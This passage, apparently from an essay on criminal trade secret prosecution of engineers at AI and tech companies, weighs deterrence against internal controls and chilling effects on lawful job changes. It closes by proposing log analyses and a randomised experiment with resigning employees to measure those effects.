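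Controls can slow engineers down, because they work faster when they can read one another's designs. Searle's argument implies that a credible criminal law lets companies share more freely internally. But controls and prosecution are partly complementary. Better logs raise the chance of discovery, which makes the threat of prosecution more believable, and prosecution can lead to punishment, which controls can't impose. If a company has to choose where to spend more money, the research supports detection over lobbying for longer sentences.

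### The effect on lawful job changes

A law that deters theft can also deter engineers from legitimately changing jobs. Dreyfuss and Lobel argue that strong trade secret protection holds down salaries and makes employees less likely to move, which slows innovation. They cite Buccafusco and Masur, who argue that criminal penalties for infringing intellectual property often do more harm than good by discouraging legitimate innovation. Some members of Congress had similar worries in 1996 and insisted that the Attorney General's office approve every prosecution under the Act for its first five years.

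The danger of deterring lawful job moves is greatest where the legal line is unclear. An engineer who knows how their employer trains its models may not know which parts of that knowledge are general skill. Even a small chance of an FBI search could persuade them to stay, which benefits the employer whether or not anyone steals. According to Proskauer, Rivos and the former Apple employees alleged in their counterclaims that Apple used illegal measures to intimidate staff who were thinking of leaving.

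Engineers can take some reassurance from the cases described here, since most concern copied files or photographs, and an engineer can change jobs without taking either. AI researchers also still move between competitors, as xAI complained in its suit against OpenAI. But these moves don't show how many others stayed in their jobs for fear of prosecution. That fear may be worse for engineers of Chinese descent, as it was for the scientists who withdrew from collaborations after the China Initiative. The evidence that trade secret law reduces job mobility mostly concerns civil law and employment contracts, so it can't show how much prosecutions add to the effect.

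### Data that would settle it

Companies already hold the most useful evidence in their old logs. Several large employers could apply one fixed rule to them, such as counting the employees who sent restricted files to a personal account in their final year at the company. Because the rule would be the same for the months before and after a publicised arrest, better detection couldn't explain a change in the count. Comparing engineers who were likely to have heard about the arrest with those who weren't would help rule out other causes.

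Better still, a company could run an experiment, randomly assigning people who resign to get its usual reminder about confidential files, a notice that it logs every transfer, or a notice describing recent prison sentences. Comparing the groups would show whether the certainty of being caught or the severity of punishment had more effect. If 50 in every 10,000 leavers normally took files and a notice halved that, each group would need about 9,400 leavers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could manage this alone, but several could pool their results.

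The Justice Department could replace one of the invented numbers in the formula by publishing how many referrals it receives and how many it turns down. Measuring the effect on lawful job moves would require employment records for engineers who never took anything, from before and after an arrest at their company. Apple's car project would be a difficult place to start, because the company moved about 200 people off it in early 2019, Bloomberg reported, just after Chen's arrest.
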